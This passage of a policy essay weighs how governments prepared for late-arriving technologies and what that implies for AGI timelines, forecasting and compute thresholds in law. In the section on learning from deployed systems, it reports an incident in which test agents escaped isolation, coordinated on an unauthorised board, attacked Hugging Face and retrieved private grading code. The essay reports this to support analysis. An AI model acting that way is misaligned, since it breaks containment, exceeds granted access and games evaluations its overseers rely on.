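Preparations may have been more likely to keep their value when fewer guesses had to be right. The seabed treaty's economic terms depended on when mining would start, how profitable it would be, how fast demand for nickel would grow and who would control the equipment. If four independent guesses each have a 70% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only 24%. Post-quantum encryption depended on only two guesses, that systems based on factoring and elliptic curves might fail and that their replacements would not, regardless of when the old systems failed or who broke them.

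Some guesses are easy to miss, such as one Mathlouthi points out in the 1972 London Convention, a treaty on dumping waste at sea. The treaty excluded discharges from seabed mining on the assumption that a seabed regime would cover them, but that regime still has no finished rules for mining.

Triggers explain much less about why preparations kept their value. Nauru activated the seabed treaty's two-year clause, but Greenpeace (2026) notes that nobody has received a commercial mining contract as a result. The trigger worked, but the rules it was meant to bring into force were unfinished. American fusion regulators managed without a clear trigger. No one had written a trigger for AI finding weaknesses in encryption either, so officials had to improvise. None of the five cases is a fair test of triggers, which would need a finished measure and a trigger that interested parties could not set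 off by themselves.

Being easy to revise did not reliably help a preparation keep its value. The Foresight Guidelines were easy to revise but went unused. Governments overrode the seabed treaty's economic terms before many people had a stake in them, even though the treaty was very hard to amend.

A rule that is easy to revise is also easy to weaken. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little of it would breed resistant bacteria. Stewart (2023), in *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk*, describes what followed. Britain restricted sales of the drug in 1947, after consulting Fleming and other scientists. Two years later, researchers discovered by accident that antibiotics make livestock grow faster. This unexpected use made a sound rule expensive to keep, and in 1953 Parliament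 changed the law to allow antibiotics in animal feed, although one member asked "whether we have all gone mad to want to give penicillin to pigs". An official report recommended a partial ban only in 1969.

Low upkeep helps a preparation survive, whether or not it is any good. The Foresight Guidelines and the 1980 American seabed act both cost almost nothing to keep, but the act, a stopgap, now threatens the treaty system. Fusion research cost billions, but it was worth much more to later engineers than the cheap timetable that went with it. Still, when nobody knows how long a preparation will have to last, the cost of upkeep can determine whether it was worth making.

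### A worked example

Suppose a government can prepare for a technology by spending 10 units on either a specific rule, such as a detailed statute, or a general capacity, such as a regulator with trained staff. The technology is equally likely to arrive in 5 years, in 20 years, in 40 years or never.

The numbers in this example are invented. The rule would be worth 100 if the technology arrived immediately, but it loses a tenth of its remaining value each year as the technology moves away from what the drafters imagined. If the technology arrives after *t* years, the rule is worth 100 × 0.9ᵗ. The capacity is worth 40 whenever the technology arrives. If it never arrives, both are worth nothing.

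| Arrival | Value of specific rule | Value of general capacity | Total upkeep at 1 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 5 | 59 | 40 | 5 |
| Year 20 | 12 | 40 | 20 |
| Year 40 | 1.5 | 40 | 40 |
| Never | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Average | 18 | 30 | 26 |

After subtracting the initial cost, the rule is worth about 8 and the capacity 20, assuming that the rule needs no upkeep and that the capacity's everyday use covers its upkeep. If the capacity has no everyday use and costs 1 a year until the technology arrives, or for 40 years if it never does, its net value falls to about −6, and the government would have done better to do nothing. The capacity is worth more than the rule only if everyday use covers more than about 55% of the upkeep.

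The comparison also depends on the date. Let *p* be the chance of arrival in year 5, and keep the other three outcomes equally likely. If the capacity pays for its own upkeep, the rule and the capacity are worth the same when

59*p* + 4.5(1 − *p*) = 40*p* + 26.7(1 − *p*)

which gives a *p* of about 54%. Above that, the government should choose the specific rule.

With the original, equal chances, the self-funding capacity also does worse than the rule if it is worth less than about 24 at arrival instead of 40. If it is worth 40 but people value a benefit 3% less for each year they wait for it, its lead over the rule shrinks from about 12 to 2.5. The example therefore doesn't prove that general preparations are better. They do well when the date is very uncertain and somebody else pays for the upkeep, which describes Britain's embryo regulator but not the Foresight Institute.

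### The option to wait

The government could also keep the choice open by writing nothing yet. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains what this is worth with the example of a forest that its owner wants to turn into farmland. The owner knows roughly what the crops would earn, but not whether the forest contains something valuable, such as useful genetic information. Clearing the forest now would destroy it, while an owner who waits can find out what it contains and still clear it later. Quasi-option value is the expected gain from being able to wait and learn, compared with the best choice the owner could commit to today.

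Lawmaking is similar. Parisi, Fon and Ghei (2001), in *The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking*, treat a new law as an investment that lawmakers can't fully recover if it turns out badly. Fagan and Khan summarise the model as giving four reasons to delay a rule:

- Lawmakers can't recover the cost of making it.
- The legal environment is becoming more certain.
- The rule will be worth more later.
- Its immediate benefits are small.

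A detailed rule for a technology that nobody has built usually meets all four conditions.

In the worked example, suppose the government can wait until the technology is two years away and then write the rule. The rule would be worth 81 at arrival and cost 10, and the government would pay for it only if the technology was coming. The average gain is 0.75 × 71, or about 53, far more than the value of either early preparation. Even if the government could miss the warning and gain nothing, waiting is better than the self-funding capacity as long as the chance of getting the two-year warning is above about 38%.

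But a government can't write a good rule in two years unless it already employs people who understand the subject. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already had such people when it waited to write rules for fusion. Much of the value of a general capacity may be that it makes it safe to wait.

Delay also gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved, as the OECD chapter points out. People can learn some things only once a law is in force, a possibility that Parisi and colleagues add to their basic model. Britain, for example, learned how badly its law defined an embryo partly because campaigners tested the definition in court.

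The argument for waiting is much weaker if delay does permanent harm. The OECD's example is global warming, where postponing action avoids wasted spending but allows more damage. Delay also does permanent harm in encryption, because better encryption can't protect messages that spies have already recorded, so cryptographers were right not to wait for certainty.

Even where waiting is sensible, its benefit may be modest. The OECD chapter cites a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica where option value mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. Decisions can also stay open for too long. *Generic Lessons Learned About Societal Responses to Emerging Technologies* (Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues, 2009) reports that most countries dealing with radioactive waste had moved to decision processes that "maintain choice". After half a century of study, the United States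 still had about 60,000 tonnes in temporary storage and no agreement on where to put it. The delay was mainly a failure to agree, though it is hard for an outsider to distinguish from prudence.

### Could the preparers learn from their mistakes?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for historical precedents because it worried that preparations for AI would have to work without practice. Its *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020) examined 20 possible precedents, from the Swiss army's mountain fortifications to the year 2000 computer bug. The group wanted cases in which people had acted on a severe and complicated problem decades ahead, with little scientific support, few similar past problems to learn from and little feedback on whether their efforts were working.

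The researcher Rick Korzekwa scored each case from 0 to 10 on seven criteria and took a weighted average. The weights were 20 for years in advance, 10 for lack of feedback, 5 for complexity of the prediction, 3 for novelty, and 2 each for severity, lack of scientific concern and specificity of the solution. The first two criteria therefore made up 68% of the total weight. A high score meant that the problem was hard to prepare for, not that the preparation succeeded.

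The cases' scores averaged 5.6, and Korzekwa found no clear example of the kind the survey was meant to find. Early warnings about antibiotic resistance scored highest, at 7.11, followed by Open Quantum Safe, a project to develop quantum-resistant encryption, at 6.80.

The most interesting finding was that even people who seemed to have only one chance had usually found something to learn from. On a scale where a high score meant little feedback, the cases averaged 3.8 and none scored above 7. The Swiss could see which weapons and tactics worked in other countries' wars, and planners in New Orleans before Hurricane Katrina could study earlier hurricanes. The heavy weighting of feedback does not explain this result, because feedback still lowered the overall scores when all the criteria counted equally.

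The survey is consistent with two interpretations and can't determine which is right. Feedback may be more common than people expect, in which case those preparing for AI will probably get some too. Or AI may be unusual in how little feedback is available.

The survey was also very quick. Korzekwa spent about 30 minutes on each case, and nobody else scored them. The high estimates were on average 80% above the low ones, and more than half the cases might have outscored the best example AI Impacts already had. Such a quick review can miss a lot. It put its top-scoring lead, Fleming's warning, more than 20 years before the first documented penicillin-resistant bacteria, but Stewart's later study for the same group found that doctors had seen resistant infections in 1942, three years before the warning. Stewart still thinks the warning came about 20 years before resistance became urgent and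 widespread.

Despite these limits, feedback helps explain why post-quantum encryption did so well even though it was specific and had little everyday use. Cryptographers could find the flaws in Rainbow and SIKE without a quantum computer, and fusion researchers could measure their progress in the laboratory. But there was no assembler on which to test the safeguards in the Foresight Guidelines, and no mine on which to test the nickel formula. Feedback deserves some suspicion as an explanation because it was proposed after the exceptions were known, but it fits the record better than triggers or low upkeep do.

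Feedback is useful only if somebody acts on it. British ministers had more than four years after the news of Dolly to fix their 1990 law, but didn't. In the 1940s the bacteriologist Mary Barber ran hospital trials of restricted antibiotic use that could have guided policy, but Stewart found that her work went largely unnoticed.

### Leo Szilárd and the atomic bomb

Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist, was the best example AI Impacts already had, with a score of 7.24. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and patented it in secret the next year, eleven years before the first atomic bomb. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* describes the patent as a reasonably good case of acting early with little feedback, partly because other scientists took no interest for at least five years.

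They had good reason, because the patent described what would happen if a neutron could set off a reaction that released more neutrons, and nobody knew of such a reaction. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that Szilárd wanted to start his experiments with iridium, which is fifteen places from uranium in the periodic table. Wellerstein calls him "half-crank and half-visionary".

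The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, commissioned Katja Grace to find out whether Szilárd's foresight had done any good, and summarised the results in *New report* (2015). It is unclear whether Szilárd meant the patent to keep the idea secret or to interest the military, but it did neither. Wellerstein is more confident that he wanted official attention, and thinks the patent helped mainly by keeping him working on the problem. When German chemists discovered fission in late 1938, he was better prepared than anyone to see what it meant.

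Szilárd then asked other physicists not to publish work on chain reactions. Scientists in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France refused and published in the spring of 1939. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022), Joliot-Curie, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer had independently seen the possibility of a chain reaction within about a week of the news of fission. Secrecy would therefore probably not have lasted long even if Joliot-Curie had cooperated. MIRI concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German bomb project somewhat, but that this may not have mattered much because the project fell behind for other reasons.

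Leo Szilard's best-known action, the letter he and Albert Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939, did less than its reputation suggests. It led to a small committee, which Ord describes as badly run and short of resources. The United States made a major effort only after an Australian physicist working for the British programme flew over to find out why the Americans had not responded to a British report on the bomb. Ord calculates that the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the last three years of the project as in the first three. Wellerstein doubts that the letter had any effect on when the bomb was finished.

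The system for reviewing physics papers before publication was the part of Szilárd's work that lasted. It failed to keep the chain reaction secret, but it continued under government control and became part of the Manhattan Project's secrecy. The people who set it up expected it to be temporary. Wellerstein says even military planners thought most of the secrecy would end soon after the war, but the secrecy became permanent. The review system was a success judged by its later use, but it is also a clear case of lock-in.

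### Forgotten preparations and deliberate restraint

These cases are not a random sample. AI Impacts found its leads by searching the internet, asking friends and colleagues, and offering a bounty. The five technologies are well known partly because people had strong hopes or fears about them. A technology that came a few years late, after sensible and boring preparation, is unlikely to appear in histories.

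Historians' choice of cases could easily make specific rules look worse than they are. Suppose half of all specific rules are useless, but historians are three times as likely to write about a useless one. Readers will then think that 75% of specific rules are useless. A useless rule leaves a text that anyone can mock decades later, whereas a capable office that never had anything to do may leave only old budgets. The apparent advantage of general capacity may be partly due to this difference.

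A technology may also be absent because people chose not to build it. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes technologies that people delayed or abandoned even though many at the time thought them inevitable. The physicist Edward Teller planned a nuclear weapon about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. Governments undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Maas's longer list has about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need much more research.

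Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens. Weapons that were never built get little mention in histories, and later readers assume they would never have worked. Those readers may then mistake successful restraint for a false alarm.

That is a fair warning, but it is just as easy to mistake an ordinary failure for restraint. Maas's own examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, which were expensive as well as risky, and French hovertrains, which failed because of conflicts of interest among officials. For centuries English investors avoided mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Their mistake delayed the technology, but nobody had decided to delay it. Maas also acknowledges that some conditions that helped restraint in the past, such as a long development period without profitable products, are weaker or absent for AI.

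AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* looks at three cases with very large potential benefits: cooling the planet artificially, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. In each case, social norms or regulation seem to have held the technology back. The main doubt is whether anyone able to pursue them would have gained enough personally to be strongly tempted. For example, an earlier covid vaccine could have saved many thousands of lives but might not have earned its manufacturer much more money.

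The nuclear case also shows how a rule can affect the evidence used to judge it. Strict regulation and public opposition led companies to build fewer plants, so engineers had less chance to learn how to build them cheaply, and the technology stayed expensive. An early rule could hold back another technology in the same way, and critics might then cite the slow progress as proof that the rule was unnecessary.

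When a technology doesn't arrive, one way to tell restraint from a bad forecast is to ask whether anyone had both the ability and a good reason to go ahead with it. Nobody has known how to build a molecular assembler. Governments and investors were trying to build fusion plants, so restraint doesn't explain the lack of plants. Low metal prices probably did more than the treaty to keep American companies from mining the seabed.

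Human cloning since 2013 is the hard case for the worked example, which gives a rule no value if the technology never arrives. That is wrong if the rule helped keep the technology from arriving. If the bans stopped even one capable doctor from trying to clone a child, they had value equal to the harm they prevented.

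## How is AGI unlike the technologies that came late?

The early record of artificial general intelligence (AGI) looks much like that of fusion power, because its pioneers also predicted dates that proved too early. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer could imitate a person in typed conversation so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of telling the two apart after five minutes. No program managed this by 2000. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that questioners in such a test had taken GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, for the human 73% of the time.

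Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two American founders of the field, expected faster progress. In *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), they predicted that within ten years a computer would win the world chess championship and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A program settled the Robbins conjecture, an old problem in algebra, in 1996, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion a year later. In 1965 Simon added that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". That is close to what people now call AGI, and no machine was near it by 1985.

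The narrower forecasts came true, but 25 to 30 years late. Anyone who had built an institution around them in 1960 would have needed to keep it going for most of a career.

### Forecasts that were too slow

More recently, forecasters have tended to make the opposite mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, the people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated AI the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and not by much. The progress they expected in six months took six to 18. In December 2024 more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved it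 in September, although formal validation could take years.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has moved its dates in both directions. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, depicted AI automating AI research and becoming superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later revised to 75%. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers.

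The largest change came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most bullish forecaster had given this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

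Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, uses a much lower bar. His "minimal AGI" is an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He expects "full AGI", which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years later. Digg reported on 25 November 2026 that Legg now puts the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. This is a small change from 2011, when he was already writing that AGI would arrive in about 2028. Legg's boss, Demis Hassabis, expects AI with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities in two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

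These forecasts agree less than they appear to, because a system could easily meet Legg's minimal standard and fail the AI Futures Project's. They are also not independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many people reconsidering their forecast dates that month because of a single report.

### How good is the evidence?

That report was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was therefore making progress 1.7 times as fast, enough to fit a year's progress into seven months. Their model had given this less than a 4% chance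 of happening so soon.

Anthropic said in a securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). Anthropic also estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate is less reliable than the code figure because it depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

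Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed METR's findings but then had doubts. A company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing power for experiments, so some of what was credited to AI probably came from the extra computing power.

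Tadepalli also distrusts what the researchers say about themselves. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold gain would mean Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about such a trade, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount. That implies they work about 1.3 times faster, which would speed up overall progress by only 10–12%. But OpenAI's question compared the newest models with the older GPT-5.2, so these estimates exclude any speedup GPT-5.2 had already provided.

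Another possibility is that Anthropic was catching up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress on benchmarks roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. AI agents could hardly have caused OpenAI's speedup, so they may not have caused Anthropic's either.

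There is a similar argument about the data on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

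But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements all at once. If so, the rate should drop again when the backlog runs out. Loss also measures only part of what a model can do. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

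The proofs in mathematics are the firmest evidence, because a computer can check every step. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed it the next day. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025.

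It is less clear how far this ability extends to work that is harder to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark extrapolations with records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. The extrapolation implies that the best models can complete, four times out of five, a task that would take a person almost 27 hours. OpenAI's records suggest about 12 minutes, and Google's about nine. Some of that gap may come from staff giving the models impossible tasks, and Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, but such a large gap is hard to explain away.

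AI progress has clearly sped up, and AI is probably responsible for a good part of that. The case for AGI arriving in a particular year is much weaker. Still, people preparing for fusion or molecular assemblers never had to ask whether the technology was already helping to build its successor.

### Learning from systems already in use

People already use partial versions of AGI every day. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. People preparing for AGI can therefore watch real systems fail, whereas the Foresight Guidelines dealt with assemblers, which no one had built.

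In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, could attack computer systems. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), five agents also ran commands on its own research computers and retrieved private grading code.

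OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Engineers learned from it that their isolation didn't work and that hundreds of agents could join in a single attack. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its safeguards were inadequate, so the courts may soon test the law as well. British ministers learned about the gap in their cloning law in much the same way, but there were no cloned embryos in the country at the time.

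This kind of feedback has limits. A barrier that contains today's agents may not contain more capable ones, so a run of successful tests could be falsely reassuring. The companies also own most of the evidence, as the redactions in METR's report on Anthropic showed. Fusion researchers, by contrast, could publish a disappointing plasma experiment without revealing much to a competitor.

### An arrival without a date

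AGI may not arrive on a recognizable day. People knew when Dolly was born, and they will know if a quantum computer factors a 600-digit number. But by late 2026 AI could help prove the Riemann hypothesis and yet, if Naam is right, could not reliably finish a research task at OpenAI that would take a person 15 minutes. A system might meet Legg's standard for minimal AGI years before it meets his standard for full AGI, and critics could reasonably deny that minimal AGI counts as AGI.

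This makes "AGI" a poor trigger for a law or treaty. American fusion officials had similar trouble with their plan to wait until commercial use was "more predictable". A trigger based on a measurable ability would leave less room for argument, though Kaplan's doubts about loss show that a good measure is hard to pick. The same problem also makes the Collingridge dilemma harder to apply, because a technology can be at an early stage for lawyers in the same year that it reaches a late stage for programmers.

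### A technology that speeds up its own development

AI already does some of the work of improving AI. A fusion plant would not design a better fusion plant, and molecular assemblers, which were meant to build more assemblers, were never built. Because AI contributes to its own progress, small disagreements about its current state can become large disagreements about when AGI will arrive.

Suppose AGI still needs as much progress as researchers used to make in four years without AI's help. If AI speeds up the work by 10%, as OpenAI's survey implies, AGI is about 44 months away. At a steady 1.7 times the old pace, it is 28 months away. If the pace starts at 1.7 times and doubles every year as the AI improves, it is 17 months away. Nobody knows whether four years is the right amount, and progress may also get harder as the easy improvements run out.

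AI can also help people prepare, as it did when it exposed the weakness in the signature scheme HAWK before anyone relied on it. But legislatures, courts and treaty conferences will not speed up nearly as much, since people still have to read the drafts and agree to them. AI's help is also only as useful as the AI is reliable. Lifland and colleagues think that companies are not on track to make a Superhuman AI Researcher share their aims, and that using one that doesn't share them to improve itself would be extremely dangerous.

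### Who is paying

Fusion's 1980 timetable failed partly because Congress never provided the money, whereas AI developers don't depend on an annual vote for funding. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning about $100 billion a year by July 2026, a level that superforecasters had not expected even by the end of the year. By September Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year. At that rate, it earns about as much in three weeks as Commonwealth Fusion Systems has raised in total.

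Private investment alone doesn't guarantee that a technology will arrive. Companies also invested in seabed mining in the 1970s, and left when metal prices fell. AI companies, by contrast, already sell a product, though a financial crash could still delay the next one. The money mostly makes preparation harder. In 1982 diplomats could bargain over a mining industry with few vested interests, whereas anyone who writes rules for AI has to deal with some of the richest companies in the world.

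### Why the wider effects may still be slow

The most serious argument that society has more time comes from people who accept that AI is transformative. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They do not consider such technologies mundane, a point they had to repeat in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025). They argue that an invention changes the economy only after people turn it into products and organisations rearrange themselves to use those products. The economic historian Paul David found that electricity did little for American productivity until about forty years after the first power stations, because factories had to be redesigned around electric motors.

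In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that AI may discover drugs much faster, but patients benefit only after clinical trials, which take years. They ask whether testing could safely become faster. They also argue that the gap between AI's performance on checkable and open-ended tasks is growing. In their first experiments on open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced.

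The figures for 2026 mostly support them on employment. HRD America reported US unemployment of 4.0% in November, with payrolls down by only 6,000. Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Companies may not always give the real reason for layoffs, and they can use AI to avoid hiring without dismissing anyone, so the true effect could be several times larger and still be small by comparison.

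Adoption is harder to interpret. ChatGPT grew very quickly, from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025. Yet Todd reports that AI assisted with only 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. That was more than most forecasters had expected, but it is a much smaller change than reorganising a factory. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026), the historian Lee Vinsel calls the way people are adopting AI so normal that it is boring.

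This offers limited comfort because Narayanan and Kapoor's framework assumes no sudden break in the trend. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He doubts that any laboratory achievement could suddenly put everyone out of work, and that seems right. But labour figures from before such a break can't show what would happen after it.

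The other limit is that harm doesn't always require adoption. A hospital must change its routines before it benefits from AI, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need anyone there to adopt them. The weaknesses that AI companies found in current encryption mattered for the whole internet within days. The slow-diffusion argument is therefore much stronger for jobs and growth than for security.

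### Which lessons carry over?

The warning against detailed rules that depend on many guesses applies fully to AI. A law written in 2022 that assumed all AI systems were chatbots would already fit today's agents badly. Preparations that have everyday uses look better for AI than for any of the five older technologies, because AI systems that need supervision already exist.

The case for waiting is weaker for AGI. American regulators could wait to write fusion rules because nobody was about to switch on a fusion power plant. AGI may not come with such clear warning. Between August and November 2026, the warning time that the AI Futures Project's forecasters expected shrank by more than a year, and a government that had been counting on two years' notice could not have made up the lost time.

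The example of the specific rule and the general capacity shows roughly how much this matters. The rule was the better choice only if the chance of arrival in five years was above 54%. If early arrival means two years, the rule has less time to go out of date, and the threshold falls to about 35%. That is the bottom of the AI Futures Project's range for AI that surpasses top experts by the end of 2027. But rules about AI probably age faster than the 10% a year in the example. If they lose 30% a year, the general capacity is the better choice unless the chance of early arrival is above 75%.

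This assumes that the capacity is ready in time. If it is worth nothing in two years because the government is still recruiting experts, the threshold drops back to 35%, even with the faster ageing. The main risk to a preparation from late arrival is upkeep, which a government can reconsider every year, whereas early arrival leaves no time to finish, which nobody can fix afterwards.

Planning for early arrival does not require believing the November forecasts. Simon was an expert too, and his forecast was wrong. The AI Futures Project's own range leaves at least a 35% chance that AI will not surpass top experts before 2028. But a planner who gives early arrival even a one-in-three chance can't treat it as a minor part of a plan for the 2030s.

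## Which preparations for AGI would be worth having at any arrival date?

A government that takes the possibility of AGI in 2027 seriously must still decide how much to spend on preparing for it to arrive in 2045. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nobody should plan around a single date. Well-informed experts disagree by decades, and most are very unsure of their own estimates. At the time, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Yet he saw only a 27% chance that this would happen by then, and at least a 10% chance that it would happen after 2050.

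Ord warns officials against picking whichever plausible arrival date for AGI suits them, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for the experts to agree, which probably won't happen until it is too late for anything except a crude response.

Ord wants governments to spend somewhat more on early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because they would be least prepared for it. But people who already work on AI risk may have focused too much on early arrival and neglected slow projects, such as founding a research field or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much influence. In March Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book would keep about 80% of its expected value.

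The forecasts of November 2026 weaken the case for writing the book. For someone who now sees a 60% chance that it will come too late, its expected value is only 40% of what it would be if it were sure to be finished in time. It is still worth writing if, finished in time, it would do more than 2.5 times as much good as the best quick project. On Ord's figure, the threshold is only 1.25 times.

Probability alone doesn't settle how to divide the effort, because the same work may do more good if AGI comes at one date than at another. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls this "leverage" and compares three cases, in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. For work on preventing AI from seizing power, leverage is

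(reduction in the chance of a takeover) × (value of the future if there is no takeover)

The note gives two separate guesses at the second term. Both are highest for 2035, one by 29% over 2027 and the other by 54%. The reasons given are that a sudden early arrival would make it easier for a few people to take control, and that a late one would give authoritarian governments more influence. On these figures, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would need to cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to have more leverage there. Forethought thinks experienced researchers probably can, because they can start at once. Donors probably can't, because new organisations could not absorb tens of billions of dollars so quickly.

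The note's authors acknowledge that the arithmetic is fragile. Their absolute figures differ by a factor of three to five, and they say they might have ranked the dates differently on another day. The point about people and money is more reliable, since it depends mainly on how fast an organisation can hire. It also suggests looking for preparations that would be useful at several dates, so that less depends on the split.

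### Rules tied to a number

Lawmakers who want to regulate only the most powerful AI models need to identify them before anyone has tested them. Most have used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10²⁶. Developers can estimate their training compute in advance, and small companies can be sure they fall below the threshold.

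The Commission's first draft of the European act, published in April 2021, had no such number because it had no rules for general-purpose models. It classified AI systems mainly by their intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants would count as high-risk, while a spam filter would not. A large language model can do both jobs and thousands of others, so it didn't fit this scheme. Fortunately, lawmakers were still negotiating when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and they added a chapter on general-purpose models before the act came into force in August 2024. Britain's 1990 cloning clause had a similar flaw, but it was already law when Dolly was born.

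The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the act set August 2026 as the date when the Commission could start fining companies that broke them. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the act's older rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

Numerical thresholds in laws can go out of date too. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model, built on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure excludes the company's earlier experiments, but a bill that counted the cost of training would probably have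 excluded them too.

Compute thresholds become outdated in the same way, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Suppose the amount needed falls to a third each year. Matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2025 would take about 10²⁵ in 2027, which is below California's threshold and barely above Europe's. By 2030 it would take about 4 × 10²³, far below both.

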